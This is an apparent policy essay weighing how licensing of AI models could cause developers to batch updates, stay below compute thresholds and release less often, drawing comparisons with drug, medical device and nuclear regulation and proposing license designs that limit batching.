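Drug regulation shows what can happen when improvements to an approved product also need approval. *Approaches to Design an Efficient, Predictable Global Post-approval Change Management System* (Vinther, Ramnarine and colleagues, 2024) presents 2019 to 2021 data from 18 large companies on 146,550 approvals of changes to the manufacture and quality control of drugs already on sale. About 28% of the approvals took more than six months. Getting one change approved everywhere usually takes three to five years, because each country reviews it separately.

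Some companies wait until a certain number of countries have approved a change before making it anywhere. Those that don't wait have to make several versions of the same product. One of the researchers recalls a vaccine maker that produced 83 batches in a year to 55 different specifications. Vinther and colleagues conclude that the delays discourage companies from improving their products.

The researchers work for the drug industry and want lighter rules. Their data cover how long approvals took but not whether companies bundled changes. Much of the delay comes from having dozens of regulators rather than from approval itself. AI developers would face the same problem if many countries each required a license.

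Medical devices that contain AI are a closer comparison. In the European Union, an update to such a device may count as a significant change and require a new assessment. According to *The proposed reform of the Medical Device Regulation* (Freyer, Cobbaert and colleagues, 2026), the cost and paperwork often lead manufacturers to sell the device with a fixed model. As patients and medical practice change, a fixed model can become less accurate, which can make the device less safe.

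This is the most direct evidence that requiring approval can keep AI from being updated, but Freyer and colleagues do not measure how many manufacturers hold updates back, and one of the researchers works for the device maker Philips. The rules also leave manufacturers some room to avoid review. *Exploring Impediments Imposed by the Medical Device Regulation EU 2017/745* notes that the rules don't specify which changes a manufacturer has to report, so the manufacturer partly decides.

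### Size thresholds reward staying below them

A license that applies only above a certain amount of training compute also gives developers a reason to keep models small. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) says a key advantage of a threshold is that training runs below it avoid the regulatory burden. This also means that a developer takes on the expense of regulation as soon as a training run crosses the threshold.

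Suppose a license costs $160 million and each doubling of compute adds $400 million to a model's value, after paying for the extra chips and power. A run 20% above the threshold is worth only about $105 million more than one exactly at it, which is less than the license costs, so the developer stays below. Exceeding the threshold is profitable only if the run is at least 32% larger than the threshold. Developers would therefore train many models just under the threshold and none slightly above it, and those that crossed it would do so in one large step. Companies already far above the threshold would have no reason to change the size of their runs.

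In 2022 the United States restricted exports to China of advanced chips that could exchange data at 600 gigabytes per second or more. Nvidia responded by designing the A800 and H800 for Chinese customers with a data rate below that limit (Fortune, 2023). In October 2023 the government replaced the limit on communication speed with limits on computing performance and performance density. The new rules covered both chips, according to Tom's Hardware's *US Prohibits Exports of Nvidia's A800 and H800 to China*.

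By then Nvidia had been selling the H800 for nearly seven months. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its advanced V3 and R1 models largely on H800 and H20 chips, both of which Nvidia could legally sell to China at the time, according to the think tank IFP.

AI developers have even more ways to stay below a limit on training compute. *Beyond Training* (2026) lists four that earlier researchers identified:

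- fine-tuning a smaller model that someone has already trained
- reusing parts of existing models
- expanding an existing model
- spending more compute each time the model answers a question

The last method needs no extra training, and none of the existing thresholds counts it. A developer could also train a smaller model on a large model's answers, a technique called distillation. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes this as another way to get similar abilities with much less compute.

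Developers may also give up less capability by staying below the threshold. *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson, 2025) argues that each increase in training compute brings a smaller gain, so models with modest budgets will approach the best ones. If this is right, a compute threshold would lead to more small models rather than a few giant ones, but it would also miss more of the dangerous ones. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) recommends against using training compute as the only test.

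### Which nuclear problems carry over

Changing rules are the clearest parallel with nuclear power. The government forced Anthropic to withdraw Fable after its release, which Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* calls arbitrary licensing after the fact. Developers also can't plan a model around requirements they haven't seen. The administration finalized its review framework in August 2026 but had not published it by September 10, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. In October it was still unclear which models the framework covered (Conner 2026, *The Many Open Questions*).

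Export rules for AI chips have both tightened and loosened. In January 2026 the US government moved exports of Nvidia's H200 to China from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026). The law firm Pinsent Masons explains that the European Commission could raise the compute threshold to reduce the burden on developers, or lower it because models now need less compute.

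The cost of a late rule change to an AI developer would depend on what the rule required. Adding a filter to a finished model is much easier than moving cables through a reactor's concrete walls. But if a new rule forbade some of the training data, the developer might have to repeat the whole training run.

Delay matters more for AI models than for reactors. Interest on $1 billion for three months at 6% a year is about $15 million in either case. The reactor is just as useful after the wait, but if a model's use halves every six weeks, it loses 78% of its remaining use during three months off the market, unless competing models are off the market too.

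The parallel between nuclear power and AI is weaker for the separate review of each design. The US government approved early access to GPT-5.6 customer by customer, according to *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release* (Stan, 2026). That resembles custom work, because approval for one customer does little to speed up approval for the next.

A nuclear regulator can reuse its review when an owner orders an identical plant. A frontier developer's new models usually differ from its earlier ones, so an AI regulator would have to save effort by applying the same tests to different models. Trump's order directs the National Security Agency and other agencies to develop a standard process for measuring models' hacking abilities, as Just Security describes. Such a process could reduce the work in each review, although developers might start designing their models to pass the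 tests.

AI developers now get feedback quickly, but licensing could slow it down. A company that releases a model every 26 days learns from about 70 releases in five years. If approval costs pushed it to yearly releases, it would learn from five. Each release would also combine many changes, making it harder to tell which one caused a problem. The jump in ability between releases would be larger, so society would have less time to discover and prepare for new risks.

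An AI developer that needed a license only to release a model could still test it internally, while a reactor vendor can't test a design at full scale without building a plant. A license for release would therefore slow learning less than a license for training. But it would let a company use its most capable models internally before anyone outside had approved them, and some of the greatest risks may come from that use.

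### Where the comparison with reactors fails

The biggest difference from reactor licensing is that one AI license could cover any number of copies of a model. Each new reactor needs its own license and site review, even if the design is already approved. If a $160 million approval covers a model with 100 million users, it costs $1.60 per user. Licensing a model would leave its copies as granular as before, unless the regulator also required approval for each customer.

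Developers can also revise software after release, so a mistake in an early version need not last for 60 years. Getting everything right before approval is therefore less important, which is an argument for lighter review at the start and closer monitoring later. The argument doesn't hold for models whose weights the developer has published.

A reactor's output depends on its size, but an AI model can become more capable without another large training run. For example, Gemini 4 Neon has four effort levels. At the highest, it scores one point above Carbon, and at the next level down it matches Carbon's score at less than half the cost per task. Cheap improvements like this make it easier to keep releases small.

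### Fewer releases and higher costs are different problems

Licensing could make AI releases less frequent without causing negative learning, which in AI would mean that the real cost of a given level of ability rises as developers gain experience. That cost has recently been falling. At its highest effort level, Neon costs $6.44 per task on the Artificial Analysis tests, 17% less than Carbon at standard prices, and scores slightly higher.

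Suppose the cost of a given task halves every year. If developers release improvements once a year instead of continuously, customers pay about 39% more on average because they use an older model until the next release. But the cost still halves from one year to the next, so batching delays the gains without changing the learning rate.

Total costs would rise only if approval costs grew faster than other costs fell. In the next example, the cost of developing a model of a given ability halves with each generation, and approval starts at $160 million.

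| Generation | Development cost | Total if approval stays at $160 million | Total if approval cost doubles each time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $1,000 million | $1,160 million | $1,160 million |
| 2 | $500 million | $660 million | $820 million |
| 3 | $250 million | $410 million | $890 million |
| 4 | $125 million | $285 million | $1,405 million |

A stable approval cost slows the decline without stopping it, but one that keeps doubling turns the decline into an increase by the third generation. Komanoff's explanation of why nuclear rules tightened suggests how this could happen. As AI spreads and does more important work, regulators might demand more and more tests to keep the total risk from growing. Even then, the cost per user could fall if the number of users grew faster than the cost of approval.

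### License designs that limit batching

Developers would batch changes because part of the cost of each approval is fixed. If the cost were proportional to the size of the change, approving ten small changes separately would cost the same as approving them together, and developers would gain nothing by waiting. A regulator can bring costs closer to proportional in several ways, but each gives up some safety.

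| License design | Why it limits batching | What safety it gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Plan for changes agreed in advance | Foreseen updates need no new approval | Nobody outside checks each update before release |
| Exemption for small modifications | Most updates cost nothing to approve | A cheap modification can still be dangerous |
| Review in proportion to the change | Bundling saves little | Many small changes can add up to a large one |
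| Deadline with automatic approval | Delay has a limit | The regulator may run out of time on a difficult model |
| Acceptance of another country's approval | One review replaces several | No second regulator catches the first one's mistakes |
| License for the developer, not the model | A new model has no approval cost | A careful company can still release a dangerous model |

American medical device regulators already agree to plans for future changes in advance. The maker of Fibresolve, software that helps diagnose a scarring disease of the lungs, updated its AI under such a plan without a new submission. The new version had to meet the same accuracy targets as the original, according to *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System*. The EU's AI Act has a similar exception for high-risk systems, but *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* notes that the Act doesn't specify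 how precisely the developer has to describe future changes.

These plans suit a product that does one thing. A regulator can compare two versions of Fibresolve by how often each gets the diagnosis right, but no single score shows whether a general-purpose model has become more dangerous. The plans also cover only changes the manufacturer can anticipate, as Freyer and colleagues point out, but a frontier model's unexpected abilities are the ones that most need review.

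The EU exempts most modifications of general-purpose models. A company that modifies someone else's model takes on the heaviest duties only if it uses more than a third of the 10²⁵ operations that define a high-risk model. The EU's AI Office knew of no modification that large, according to Pinsent Masons. Fine-tuning usually takes less than 1% of the compute of the original training, so fine-tuning a model at the threshold would use less than a thirtieth of the limit, even if it removed the model's safeguards. A test based on what the modified model can do would catch more of these cases, but someone would have to test every modification, which would bring back part of the fixed cost.

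Short deadlines work better if the regulator has the staff to meet them. Thirty days may be enough to run a standard set of hacking tests, but not to investigate a surprising result. Licensing rules could let the regulator extend the deadline when it finds specific evidence of danger. Most releases would then stay on schedule, but developers would face less certainty about the models that worry regulators most.

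Voluntary review limits batching the most, because a developer can skip any review it finds too burdensome. Just Security objects that such a system can't bind developers who would rather not take part, and their models may be the ones that most need review.
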